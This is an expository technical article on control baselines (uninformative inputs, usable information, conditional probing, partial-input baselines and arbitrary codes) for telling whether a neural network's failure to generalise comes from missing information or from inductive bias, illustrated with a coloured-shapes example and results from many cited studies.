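# Control baselines for telling inductive bias from missing information when a neural network fails to generalise

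## What a failure to generalise can be blamed on

Control baselines are comparison experiments that researchers run to find out why a neural network fails on new cases. A neural network is a program with many adjustable weights. Training changes the weights until the outputs match the right answers on a set of examples, the training cases. Researchers then test the network on held-out cases, which were not used in training. A network fails to generalise when it performs well on the training cases but poorly on held-out cases that the intended rule also covers. Either it lacked information it needed, or it had the information and learned the wrong rule. The repair for missing information is better inputs or more varied examples, while the repair for a wrong rule is a different network or training method. An engineer cannot tell from the held-out score alone which repair to try.

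Many networks contain an encoder, which turns the input into an internal representation, a list of numbers that the remaining layers work on. To find out what a representation holds, researchers freeze the encoder's weights and train a probe, a small predictor, to recover one chosen property from the representation. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit the training data equally well. The review *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses the term more broadly, counting the training data as part of the inductive bias, along with the architecture, the optimisation procedure and the loss function (the quantity that training minimises). The narrower sense suits diagnosis better because an experimenter can change the data and the learner separately.

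"Missing information" also has two senses. The input may fail to determine the answer, or the training data may fail to determine the rule.

### An example with colours and shapes

Suppose a network has to name the shape of an object in a picture. There are four shapes (circle, square, triangle, star) and four colours (red, blue, green, yellow), which makes sixteen combinations. The training pictures show only four of them: red circles, blue squares, green triangles and yellow stars. The test pictures show the other twelve. In training, a network that answers by shape and a network that answers by colour both score 100%. At test, the network that answers by shape still scores 100%, but the one that answers by colour scores 0% because it names the shape that had that colour in training. For example, it calls a red square a circle.

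In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment of this design with three labels and several cues, each of which predicted the label perfectly in training. They call such a training set diagonal because its cells form a diagonal line in the grid of cue combinations. They trained a plain feed-forward network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer on drawings of simple objects, then measured accuracy over the whole grid, treating each cue in turn as the correct label. All three networks classified by colour, with accuracy near 100% on that cue. The feed-forward network and the transformer scored 33.3% on every other cue, exactly what a rule based only on colour would score, because colour agrees with any other cue in one cell out of three. The convolutional network also picked up a little of the scale, shape and orientation. Ten runs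 from different random starting weights gave nearly the same ranking of cues.

A red square in this example is a held-out combination, because the training pictures included red and square but never together. A purple circle would contain a held-out item, because no training picture contained anything purple. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) formalises this distinction by defining the concept space as the set of all combinations of values. A training set covers part of that space, and it may include every value without including every combination.

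A network can score very differently on new combinations of familiar values than on values outside the training range. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained image generators from scratch to draw objects with requested properties. They chose the training combinations so that every value appeared at least once and the held-out combinations tested only new pairings. Models that had seen 75% of the combinations of position and size drew the right size in 99.7% of attempts at held-out combinations. When the requested size lay outside the training range, the figure was 21.8%. Anyone reporting that a network does or does not generalise therefore needs to specify the kind of held-out case.

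### Five causes of the same score

At least five causes could explain why the network names all the training pictures correctly but gets all twelve held-out combinations wrong: the input lacks information about shape; the encoder discards that information; the training data fit more than one rule; the information is present but hard to extract; or the learner's inductive bias favours another rule. Several of these may be true at once.

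The simplest case is an input that lacks the information the network needs. If the camera is so far out of focus that only a patch of colour survives, no learner can recover the shape. The network still does well in training because colour predicts shape there. Whenever the input lacks the needed information, good training performance must come either from a cue that predicts the missing information, such as colour, or from memorising individual pictures.

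Even with a sharp camera, shape may be lost inside the network. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained an image classifier on pictures in which colour and shape coincided perfectly, froze it, and trained linear probes on its layers. The probes recovered colour almost without error. They recovered shape much less well, and in two of the layers they did worse than probes on the same network before training, even though shape predicted the label perfectly. This does not show that the encoder had removed shape, since a linear probe finds only information that lies in a linear form. But if an encoder does remove a property, the layers after it lack that information, just as the network with the blurred camera did.

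Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give a simple counting argument for undetermined training data in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. With n possible inputs, k possible answers and m inputs whose answers the learner has seen, exactly k^(n−m) functions fit the training data. At any unseen input, each of the k answers comes from an equal share of these functions. In the example, n is 16, k is 4 and m is 4, so 4^12, or 16,777,216, ways of labelling the grid fit the training data. For the red square, 4,194,304 of them give "circle", and as many give "square". A learner with no preference among the fitting functions would guess and be right a quarter of the time.

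Undetermined data can therefore never fully explain a failure to generalise. The network in the example consistently answered by colour rather than guessing. Sixteen million candidates fit the training data equally well, and whatever made the network settle on one of them is by definition inductive bias. The same would be true if the network had succeeded by answering by shape, because the training data would explain that choice no better.

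*Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2023) quantifies the inductive bias that a task requires as the negative logarithm of the share of generalising hypotheses among those that fit the training data. If the shape rule is the only acceptable labelling of the grid, its share is one in 4^12 and the task requires 24 bits. Each further combination in the training set removes 2 bits. With fifteen of the sixteen combinations in training, the last one still requires 2 bits.

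Strictly speaking, no training set determines an answer that it does not contain. In practice, people who say that the data determine a rule mean that the data single it out from a shortlist of plausible ones. If the shortlist holds only "answer by colour" and "answer by shape", one red square labelled "square" is enough to show that the rule is shape. But the shortlist may be incomplete. In a second experiment, on photographs of faces, Scimeca and colleagues made age, gender and ethnicity coincide, and found that none of the three accounted for the networks' perfect accuracy on the diagonal. They suspect that the networks used another cue, which nobody had labelled.

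How far the data narrow the choice in practice has to be measured. Sethi and colleagues varied the number of colours in which each shape appeared in training, while keeping the total at about 15,000 pictures. Accuracy on held-out combinations was near 40% when each shape came in two colours on average, between 59% and 100% with four, and 100% with six or more. Their generators received the requested colour and shape as explicit labels, so no information was missing from the input. They changed the size of the grid of shapes and colours (four or eight shapes, eight or sixteen colours) and the share of it that training covered. A larger share and a larger choice of colours both raised accuracy. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, likewise found that generalisation in vision models is driven by the diversity of combinations and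 not by more data alone.

Information can also be present in a form that is hard to extract. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates how predictive a feature is from how available it is, meaning how easily a model can extract and use it. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on strings of 32 binary digits. Half of each string carried a feature that a single linear layer can read, and the other half carried one that requires an exclusive-or (whether two digits differ), which no linear layer can compute. The exclusive-or feature matched the label 90% of the time, but in some conditions the networks suppressed it in favour of the linear feature, which was less reliable.

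A learner may prefer another rule even when the information needed for the intended one is easy to extract. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that linear probes on the convolutional layers of AlexNet, a photograph classifier, recovered shape with 77.9% accuracy and texture with only 65.6%, although AlexNet's decisions follow texture more than shape. Models that combine vision with language show a similar gap between the information available and the information used. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites earlier work in which readouts of the visual information beat the full model on tasks that depend on vision, which suggests that the problem lies in how the language part uses what it receives.

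The cleanest evidence for a preference comes from changing only the learner. In an experiment in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), every training picture is a collage of a handwritten digit and a small photograph, and either half is enough to predict the label. A network with the standard activation function (the fixed nonlinear step between layers) relied on the digit alone and scored no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. Other activation functions, which were learned, steered the network towards one half or the other on the same data.

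It is less clear why colour wins so often. Scimeca and colleagues argue that cues with a short description correspond to many more settings of the weights, so training is more likely to reach one of those settings. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) attributes the preference to variance. It argues that networks come to rely early in training on the features that vary most in the raw data, and in a set of red and green digits, the colour difference accounted for 25.43% of the variance in the images. In both accounts, the preference depends on how easily the network can extract a feature, so the explanations "hard to extract" and "prefers another rule" overlap. An experimenter can still test for a difference by painting all the objects grey. If the network then learns shape without trouble, shape was never hard to extract, and the network had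 failed to learn it only because colour was available.

### Why Shannon information cannot settle the matter

Shannon's mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), measures how much information the input X carries about the answer Y. It is the uncertainty about Y, in bits, minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows X and has unlimited computing power. It detects an input that fails to determine the answer, but it is nearly useless for identifying the other causes of failure, because any one-to-one recoding of the input leaves it unchanged.

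*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two inputs carry the same information but are not equally useful. If we replace each distinct sentence with a different whole number, the numbers carry exactly as much Shannon information about any property of the sentences as a language model's representation of them does, but they are much harder to use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point with encryption. Someone with unlimited computing power and the public key can recover the plain text from the encrypted text, so both have the same mutual information with the message's topic, yet any real reader can identify the topic far better from the plain text.

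Recoding has large effects on trained networks too. Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, shuffled the pixels of small colour photographs, using one fixed shuffle for all training and test pictures. Anyone who knows the shuffle can undo it, so no information is lost. The peak test accuracy of a convolutional network fell from 88.9% to 57.3%, while a fully connected network scored 59.3% with or without the shuffle. Convolutional layers detect patterns among neighbouring pixels, which the shuffle had scattered. The structure of a fully connected layer doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours, so the shuffle made no difference to that network.

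Sethi and colleagues report a case that exactly meets the definition of a generalisation failure. They trained generators to draw a circle from a number giving its radius, using radii from 5 to 20 pixels. When the number entered the network through a simple linear layer, 51.5% of the circles outside that range were correct. With sinusoidal and rotary encodings, both standard in language models, the figures were 7.1% and 9.9%. The network with the rotary encoding correctly drew all the training radii and 95.3% of the unseen radii in between, so it could evidently read its input. The encoding affected which rule the network applied beyond the training range.

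A still wider spread appears in arithmetic. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) trained 56 networks on one function of whole numbers, a jump along the Collatz sequence (halve an even number n; replace an odd one with (3n+1)/2). The networks differed only in the base used to write the numbers. Accuracy on new numbers was 99.7% in bases 24 and 32, and 25% in base 3. However, changing the base changed the form of the answers as well as the inputs. The networks also saw about 300 million random pairs out of 500 billion possible inputs, with hardly any repeats, so the low score in base 3 looks like a failure to learn the function rather than good training performance that didn't carry over to new numbers.

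### Usable information

Xu and colleagues repair the measure by stating who does the reading. They fix a family V of allowed predictors, for instance all linear classifiers. Each predictor in V takes an input and returns a probability for every possible answer. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average penalty that any member of V can reach, where the penalty for a case is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the right answer. H_V(Y|no input) is the same quantity for predictors that receive nothing and can only use the overall frequencies of the answers. The usable information is the difference:

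I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|no input) − H_V(Y|X)

Usable information is in bits if the logarithms are base 2. The family V must also allow a predictor to ignore its input, so that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. Researchers estimate the no-input term by training the same kind of predictor on an input that contains no information about the answer.

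A small calculation with the four shapes illustrates the definition. Each shape has a two-digit binary number: circle 00, square 01, triangle 10, star 11. Instead of this number, the learner receives three binary digits u, v and w. The first digit of the shape's number is u, and the second is 1 exactly when v and w differ. A circle therefore appears as 000 or 011, a square as 001 or 010, a triangle as 100 or 111, and a star as 101 or 110. All eight inputs are equally frequent.

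Without any input, the best prediction is a probability of 1/4 for each shape, and the penalty is −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. A lookup table that stores an answer for each of the eight inputs is always right, so its penalty is 0 and it gets 2 bits from the input. A linear classifier can use u, which narrows the choice to two shapes. It cannot use v or w, because neither digit alone gives any information about the second digit of the shape's number, and a linear classifier cannot compute the exclusive-or of the two. Its best prediction is a probability of 1/2 for each of the two remaining shapes, with a penalty of −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit.

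We can now recode the input by replacing w with a digit s that is 1 only when v and w differ. The change is reversible, since v and s determine w. But the linear classifier's penalty can now come arbitrarily close to 0, because u and s are the two digits of the shape's number.

| Input | Allowed predictors V | H_V(Y\|no input) | H_V(Y\|X) | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u, v, w | lookup tables | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
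| u, v, w | linear classifiers | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| u, v, s | linear classifiers | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

Shannon information is 2 bits in every row. Xu and colleagues describe the gain from recoding as information created by computation, in violation of the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing X cannot increase its mutual information with Y. *Data Checklist* (2024) says more cautiously that a good feature makes existing information easier to use but creates none, so the theorem holds. The disagreement is about wording, because the theorem applies to Shannon information and remains true of it.

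The meaning of "the information is present" does change, because the phrase now describes an input and a reader together. According to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), a representation that encodes a property in a highly nonlinear form can have high mutual information with that property but low usable information about it for a given family. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) take the dependence on the observer further in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. The output of a strong pseudorandom generator comes from a short program, yet an observer with realistic computing power and no access to the seed cannot distinguish it from noise. For probing, Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the choice of V is a hypothesis about the form in which a network stores a property, and that a researcher has to defend it on grounds other than the score it yields.

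Usable information has two limits for diagnosis. First, it depends on the distribution of cases. A predictor given only colour gets 2 bits about shape from the four training combinations, but 0 bits when all sixteen combinations are equally frequent. Second, it describes the best predictor in the family V, however many examples it would take to find that predictor. The lookup table gets its full 2 bits from the digits u, v and w only because it has an entry for every input, and a table filled in from the training data would have no entry for an input absent from training. A high value therefore shows that some member of V could do the task on these cases. Experiments are needed to find out whether training on only some of the cases would lead to that member, because that depends on inductive bias.

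Each experiment changes one part of the set-up. In the table, an arbitrary code is a fixed, distinct vector or symbol assigned to each item without regard to the item's properties. An oracle input gives the network the true task variables directly, such as "red, square" instead of the picture.

| Control | What it changes | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative input | the input, which becomes statistically independent of the answer | input format, answers, learner |
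| Arbitrary code | the description of each item | identity of the items, answers, split into training and held-out cases, learner |
| Control task with random labels | the label of each item type | inputs, label set, representation, probe |
| Untrained encoder | the encoder's weights, which stay at random starting values | architecture, inputs, labels, probe |
| Oracle input | the input, which now states the task variables | answers, split into training and held-out cases, the layers that learn the rule |
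| Change of learner | architecture, activation function or training procedure | inputs, answers, training data |
| Renaming and reordering, for language models | names of symbols, order of the material | the underlying problem and its solution |

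## Inputs that carry no information about the answer

A network's floor is the score it would get if its input carried no information about the answer. We need to know the floor to find out how much the network gets from its real input. Experimenters measure it by replacing the input with something statistically independent of the answer, training the same kind of network on the replacement, and testing it on held-out cases.

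A model can score surprisingly high without the input that carries the answer. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested several systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. A medical model that received only the text of the questions scored 55.3%, higher than two of the systems that also received the X-rays. One system answered "yes" whatever the X-ray showed.

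### Constants, noise and shuffled inputs

The simplest replacement is a constant, such as the same grey square for every picture, an empty string for every sentence, or a vector of zeros for every representation. *HNC* (2026), which tests models that match pictures with captions, replaces the image features with zeros of the same size and leaves the text unchanged. A constant keeps the format and dimension of the input, so the network doesn't need to be changed. It removes every difference between cases, so the best a network can do is predict the overall frequencies of the answers.

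Random noise looks a little more like real data. The experimenter draws numbers with the same mean and variance as the real inputs, and redraws them each time the network sees a case. The noise lacks the real inputs' structure, such as the similarity of neighbouring pixels.

Shuffling inputs across cases preserves their structure but removes their link with the answer, because each case receives a real input from another case chosen at random. The shuffle has to run across cases because shuffling the parts within each input often leaves most of the information in place. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) reports an example from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a network decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For pairs labelled "entailment", the language model BERT got 1.188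 bits of information about the label from the original text and 1.130 bits from the same words in random order.

A shuffle must also allow the original pairing to recur by chance. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) points out that a random label carries information if it can never be the true one. The same holds for inputs. Suppose the four shapes are equally frequent and the experimenter never pairs a picture with its own shape as the answer. A picture of a square then rules out "square", leaving three possibilities and giving the learner log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) shows the effect in a ten-class task. Test accuracy was 10.1% with labels drawn uniformly at random, but fell to 0.5% when the random labels excluded the true class, because the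 networks had learned to rule out each picture's true class.

| Replacement | What it preserves | What it destroys | Can the network memorise training cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | format, dimension | all differences between cases | no |
| Noise redrawn at every presentation | format, dimension, mean and variance | structure of the input, identity of the case | no |
| Inputs reshuffled across cases on every pass | format, dimension, full distribution of inputs | link between input and answer | no |
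| Noise drawn once per case | format, dimension, mean and variance, identity of the case | structure of the input | yes |

The last row is a warning that fixed noise is an arbitrary code, not an uninformative input. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016) replaced each small colour photograph with its own fixed pattern of random noise of matching mean and variance. Convolutional networks still reached zero training error. The patterns have no connection with the content of the photographs, but the network can store the right answer for each pattern.

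Memorising fixed noise does not help a network with new cases. *Detecting Learning vs Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports that, in a two-class task with noise inputs, networks strongly memorised the training set but had validation accuracy around 0.5. A high training score is therefore not evidence that the input contained the information the task needs.

Redrawing the noise each time an input is presented makes memorisation impossible, because no pattern repeats. If a network's training accuracy still rises well above what guessing can achieve, something in the supposedly uninformative inputs identifies the cases.

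### Why the network has to be retrained

Feeding blank inputs to an already trained network avoids training another one on them, but accuracy may then fall because the inputs lack information the network used, or because they are unlike anything in its training data.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) separated the effect of missing information from the effect of unfamiliar inputs. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but networks trained from scratch on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. So about 63 of the 76 points lost were due to the photographs' unfamiliar look, and only 13 to missing information. Hooker and colleagues conclude that a replacement value is uninformative only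 if the model has learned to treat it that way.

Shuffling at test time has the same problem. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that if a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column forces it to make predictions about pregnant men. They also simulated data from a known formula with ten features, two of them strongly correlated. When they shuffled one feature at a time, random forests and neural networks appeared to depend more on the correlated pair than on three other features with equal weight in the formula. This happened because shuffling either correlated feature produced combinations far from the training data. One remedy is to retrain with the shuffled column in place, which keeps the number of features the same and lets the model learn that the column is useless. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*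 (2026) proposes restricted shuffles that keep the altered cases closer to real ones.

A model retrained on partly altered inputs can still learn from the parts that remain. In the ImageNet experiment, the surviving tenth of the pixels was enough for 63.53% accuracy. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) warns that a retrained model will fit whatever information remains in altered data, which keeps accuracy unexpectedly high. A true no-information baseline requires replacing the whole input, or at least every part that could carry the information in question.

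Prompting a language model, without fine-tuning, can badly underestimate the floor. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Qwen3-4B received only the answer options of MMLU-Pro, a ten-option exam. It scored 23% when prompted and 41% after fine-tuning on such option lists. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends training a blind model, one that receives no images, on part of a benchmark's text and testing it on the rest. This training raised a blind model's score by 17.9 points on one visual benchmark and 13.1 on another, both built from question templates. It added little on MMMU, which draws on expert knowledge, but a small gain doesn't mean a low floor, because GPT-4o could already answer 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the image.

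A retrained control gives information about the data. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that it is a different model from the original network, so its success cannot show what a model with the full input relies on. To study the finished network, they keep its weights fixed and replace one part of the input, such as the premise, with the same part of another real example. Two unrelated sentences should almost always count as neutral, so a network that answered "entailment" before the swap should change its answer if it pays attention to the premise. They checked 50 swapped pairs by hand in each of ten datasets and found that the right answer changed in 92% to 100% of them. In their tests, GPT-3 became more accurate with more worked examples in its prompt, but it changed its answer less often when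 they swapped part of the input.

Lotfinia and colleagues exchanged each X-ray for one with the opposite label. Four systems that evidently used the image still kept about half of the answers that had been correct before the exchange. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) compares five conditions: the real scan, a blank one, one with its pixels shuffled, no scan at all, and a different scan chosen to be hard to tell apart from the real one. The comparison helps show whether a model uses the scan, but a pixel-shuffled scan isn't strictly uninformative because it keeps its original brightness.

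### What score counts as the floor

With four possible answers, 25% is the right baseline for a network whose inputs carry no information only if the answers are equally frequent. Suppose half of all the pictures show circles, a quarter squares, an eighth triangles and an eighth stars, in both training and test. A network trained on blank pictures learns to answer "circle" every time and scores 50%. If a network trained on the real pictures scores 55%, that is more than twice 25% but only 5 points above the blank-picture score. With 200 test pictures, the standard error of such a score is about 3.5 points, so the gain could be luck.

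The floor in bits changes too. If the blank-input network gives each shape a probability equal to its frequency, its average penalty is

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits,

compared with 2 bits for equally frequent shapes.

Information about the answer can lower a network's log loss without raising its accuracy. For example, the pictures might have a border that is black for every square and half of the circles, and white for everything else. Among the pictures with a black border, half are circles and half are squares. Among those with a white border, half are circles, a quarter are triangles and a quarter are stars. A network that sees only the border can do no better than 50% accuracy, the same as with blank pictures. But its lowest possible average log loss falls from 1.75 bits to 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1.5 = 1.25 bits, so the border supplies 0.5 bits of usable information.

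To estimate usable information, Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tune one copy of a model on the real inputs and another on empty strings, then compare their penalties on held-out cases. If the input is independent of the answer, the true difference is zero, whatever the label frequencies. Overfitting can distort the estimate, so a low figure may reflect too much training rather than an uninformative input. On SNLI, all four models tested gave their lowest estimates after ten passes through the training data, although accuracy had dropped only slightly, because the models had become less certain of the right answers before they started getting them wrong.

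The procedure also assumes that training and test cases come from the same distribution, and tests of generalisation often break this assumption on purpose. For example, the network that learned colour from red circles and blue squares scored 0% on the twelve held-out combinations. A network without any input would score 25% there, because each shape occurs equally often. If the colour network gives the right shape a probability of 1%, its penalty is 6.64 bits, compared with 2 bits for the network without input. Ignoring the input cannot explain a result this much worse, so the colour network must be using something whose relation to the answer changed between training and test. We can't tell from the score whether the input also contained the shape, because a network with an out-of-focus camera would fail in the same way.

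Sometimes the control scores higher than the label frequencies allow, which means that its inputs still carry information about the answer. This information often comes from the position of the correct option. If "A" is correct more often than "D" in a multiple-choice test, the frequency of each letter is a cue, so *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) compares models that see only the options with a baseline that always picks the most frequent letter. Sentence length can also be a cue, because replacing every word with a blank preserves the number of words, which predicts the answer in some datasets.

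Leakage can also come from the way the experimenter splits the data. If several recordings of one patient are spread over training and test, a network can infer the diagnosis from anything that identifies the patient. Noise drawn once per patient would identify the patient, and so would a shuffle that only exchanged recordings of the same patient. Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, tested encoders of electrical brain recordings and kept each patient on one side of the split wherever the data identified patients. Linear probes on all five encoders distinguished which of two datasets a recording came from with an AUROC of 1.000. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and chance is 0.5 whatever the class frequencies.) With shuffled labels, the average AUROC was between 0.488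 and 0.506, so the perfect score did not come from a fault in the probing procedure. In a study that pooled two such datasets, one with more dementia patients than the other, a network could beat the floor by recognising the dataset.

### Conditional probing

So far we have compared having an input with having none. Often it is more useful to compare the input with something the network could have used anyway. For example, a word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on) may be predictable from a language model's representation of the word, but in most cases it is also predictable from the word itself. Comparing the two predictions shows how much the model has added.

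Hewitt and colleagues show that subtracting a baseline probe's score from the score of a probe trained on the representation can miss information that the representation adds. The baseline might be the word's embedding, which is the vector that the model assigns to a word before looking at its context. Suppose the representation encodes part of speech only for ambiguous words, where the embedding is not enough. Most words are unambiguous, so the probe on the representation scores lower than the probe on the embedding. The subtraction then gives a negative result, even though the representation contains the information that the embedding lacks.

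Their alternative, conditional probing, works as follows:

1. Choose a baseline B and a family of probes, for instance all linear classifiers.
2. Train a probe on B joined to the representation.
3. Train a probe of the same kind on B joined to a vector of zeros as long as the representation.
4. Measure the penalty of both probes on held-out data. The penalty with the zeros minus the penalty with the representation is the usable information that the representation adds to B.

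The zeros stand for knowing nothing about the representation. Any other constant would work, and so would training on B alone. As with any measure of usable information, the probe must be able to ignore its input, which here means either part of it. A linear probe can ignore a part by setting the weights for that part to zero, but a probe whose first layer has frozen random weights cannot, because that layer mixes the parts. Extra information could then make its predictions worse.

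Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to the language model RoBERTa, using linear probes for part of speech and word embeddings as the baseline. The embeddings alone left a penalty of 0.336 bits. The table gives the penalties for a middle layer and the last layer, along with the gains calculated by both methods.

| Layer | Penalty, layer alone | Penalty, layer and embedding | Gain by plain subtraction | Gain by conditional probing |
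|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.117 | 0.109 | 0.219 | 0.227 |
| 12 | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.175 | 0.220 |

The last layer has lost 0.044 bits compared with layer 4 when measured by plain subtraction, but only 0.007 when measured by conditional probing. Most of the information lost between these layers is also available from the embedding, while the information that comes from context survives almost intact. The smaller differences need caution because errors of a few thousandths of a bit are evidently normal in these estimates. For example, adding the embedding to layer 4 raised the penalty for predicting sentiment from 0.545 to 0.549 bits, although in theory an extra input can never raise it.

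The same method can test whether an encoder trained on coloured shapes has kept the shape, by measuring how much information about shape the representation adds to a baseline of colour alone. Colour already determines shape in the four training combinations, so even a perfect encoder adds 0 bits there, while across all sixteen combinations it can add up to 2 bits. The experimenter must therefore train and test the probes on pictures in which colour does not predict shape, even though the encoder was not trained on such pictures.

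### Partial inputs and their misleading failures

Many tasks have inputs in several parts, such as a question and an image or a premise and a hypothesis. A partial-input baseline is a network trained and tested with one part missing. If it does well, the answers must be at least partly predictable without that part. In SNLI, the task is to judge whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, which should require reading both. However, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the hypothesis alone gave BERT between 0.55 and 0.59 bits of information about the label, depending on the class. The people who wrote the hypotheses had favoured certain words for certain labels.

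Dataset builders have also used the failure of a partial-input baseline as evidence that their data contain no shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, argue that this doesn't follow. The failure rules out patterns in the part of the input that the baseline was given, but a shortcut may lie in the other part or only in the combination of the two.

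They made their point by planting shortcuts in SNLI. In one version they copied each hypothesis three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the label itself. A model that sees only the hypothesis is stuck at chance, because the same sentence appears with all three labels. A model that sees both parts only has to read out the premise. This trick would not get past a premise-only baseline, so they built another version that defeats both baselines. It adds a code word to each sentence. The premise receives A, C or E and the hypothesis B, D or F, and the pair of code words determines the label:

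| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C in premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E in premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once. If the nine pairs are equally frequent, either code word alone gives 0 bits of information about the label, while both together give log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A network with the full input can therefore reach perfect accuracy from the code words without learning to interpret the sentences.

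Real data can behave similarly. In the measurements by Ethayarajh and colleagues, the premise alone gave BERT almost no information about the answer (−0.02 to 0.03 bits). But the premise and hypothesis together gave 0.5 to 0.7 bits more than the hypothesis alone, so the premise adds substantial information once the hypothesis is known. The task requires combining them, since entailment is a relation between two sentences. A partial-input baseline cannot distinguish such a legitimate combination from a planted one.

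Feng and colleagues looked for a shortcut of this kind in the original SNLI by giving their hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.10% to 74.6%, compared with 88.28% for the full input. With the noun, the model solved 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model had got wrong and that earlier work would have classed as hard. In one example, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying and the noun is "camera". No human would see a contradiction there, but children in training sentences that end with "camera" tend to be smiling, so the model correctly predicted "contradiction". Even if this pattern reflects a fact about photographs rather than an accident of the dataset, the model gets the right label without access to what the premise says about the boy, and it is likely to fail on a premise in which a boy cries in front of a camera.

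Success with a partial input also needs interpreting, because it does not always show that the test is flawed. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* reports that a fine-tuned model correctly answered 51% of the ten-option questions in the visual benchmark MMMU Pro without seeing the image or the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined the written reasoning of models that saw only the answer options. Some used a shortcut, picking the option that looked different from the rest. Others inferred the question from the options and then solved it.

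## Arbitrary codes that identify each item and nothing more

Noise drawn once per case works poorly as an uninformative input because a network can recognise each pattern and memorise an answer for it. But this also makes noise useful as an arbitrary code. If each item has its own fixed noise pattern, a network can tell the items apart but gets no other information about them from the input. Experimenters can train one network on these codes and another on real descriptions to measure what the descriptions contribute beyond identifying the items, which is mainly the resemblance between related items.

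### How to build the codes

The simplest arbitrary code is the one-hot vector. For the 26 letters of the alphabet, the network has 26 input units. The letter A sets the first unit to 1 and the rest to 0, B does the same with the second unit, and so on. All codes have length 1, and the distance between any two of them is √2, so no letter is closer to one letter than to another.

Random orthogonal vectors are one-hot vectors after a random rotation. The rotation leaves all lengths and distances unchanged but gives each code non-zero values on nearly all 26 units.

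A random binary code with a fixed number of active bits spreads each item over a few units. With three active bits out of 26, there are 2,600 possible codes. Two codes drawn at random share no active bits 68% of the time, one 29% of the time, and two or more 3% of the time, so some letters resemble each other by chance.

The experimenter can also keep the real codes and change only which item receives which code. For example, the circle might receive the vector that originally described the star, and the star the vector that originally described a square. The assignment has to stay the same throughout training and testing. If the experimenter redraws it on every pass, the codes no longer carry any information about which item is present.

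Curto, Itskov and colleagues (2012) faced the same design problem in neuroscience. In *Combinatorial neural codes from a mathematical coding theory perspective*, they needed random codes to compare with codes in which each neuron is active for a certain range of stimuli. They made one kind by shuffling the bits of each codeword separately, and another by drawing random codewords that all had the average number of active bits, rounded to a whole number. Unlike the original codes, the random ones did not reflect the distances between stimuli. Curto and colleagues note that shuffling the bits of all codewords in the same way would only have relabelled the neurons. Relabelling the inputs also makes no difference to a fully connected network, which is why one fixed shuffle of the pixels left its accuracy unchanged in Ivan's experiment.

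### What the codes should have in common with the real input

Any property that differs between the real and arbitrary codes could explain a difference in score. A code with more dimensions gives the first layer more weights to fit. A code with larger values produces larger gradients, so the network learns faster from it. The number of active units affects how much the codes overlap.

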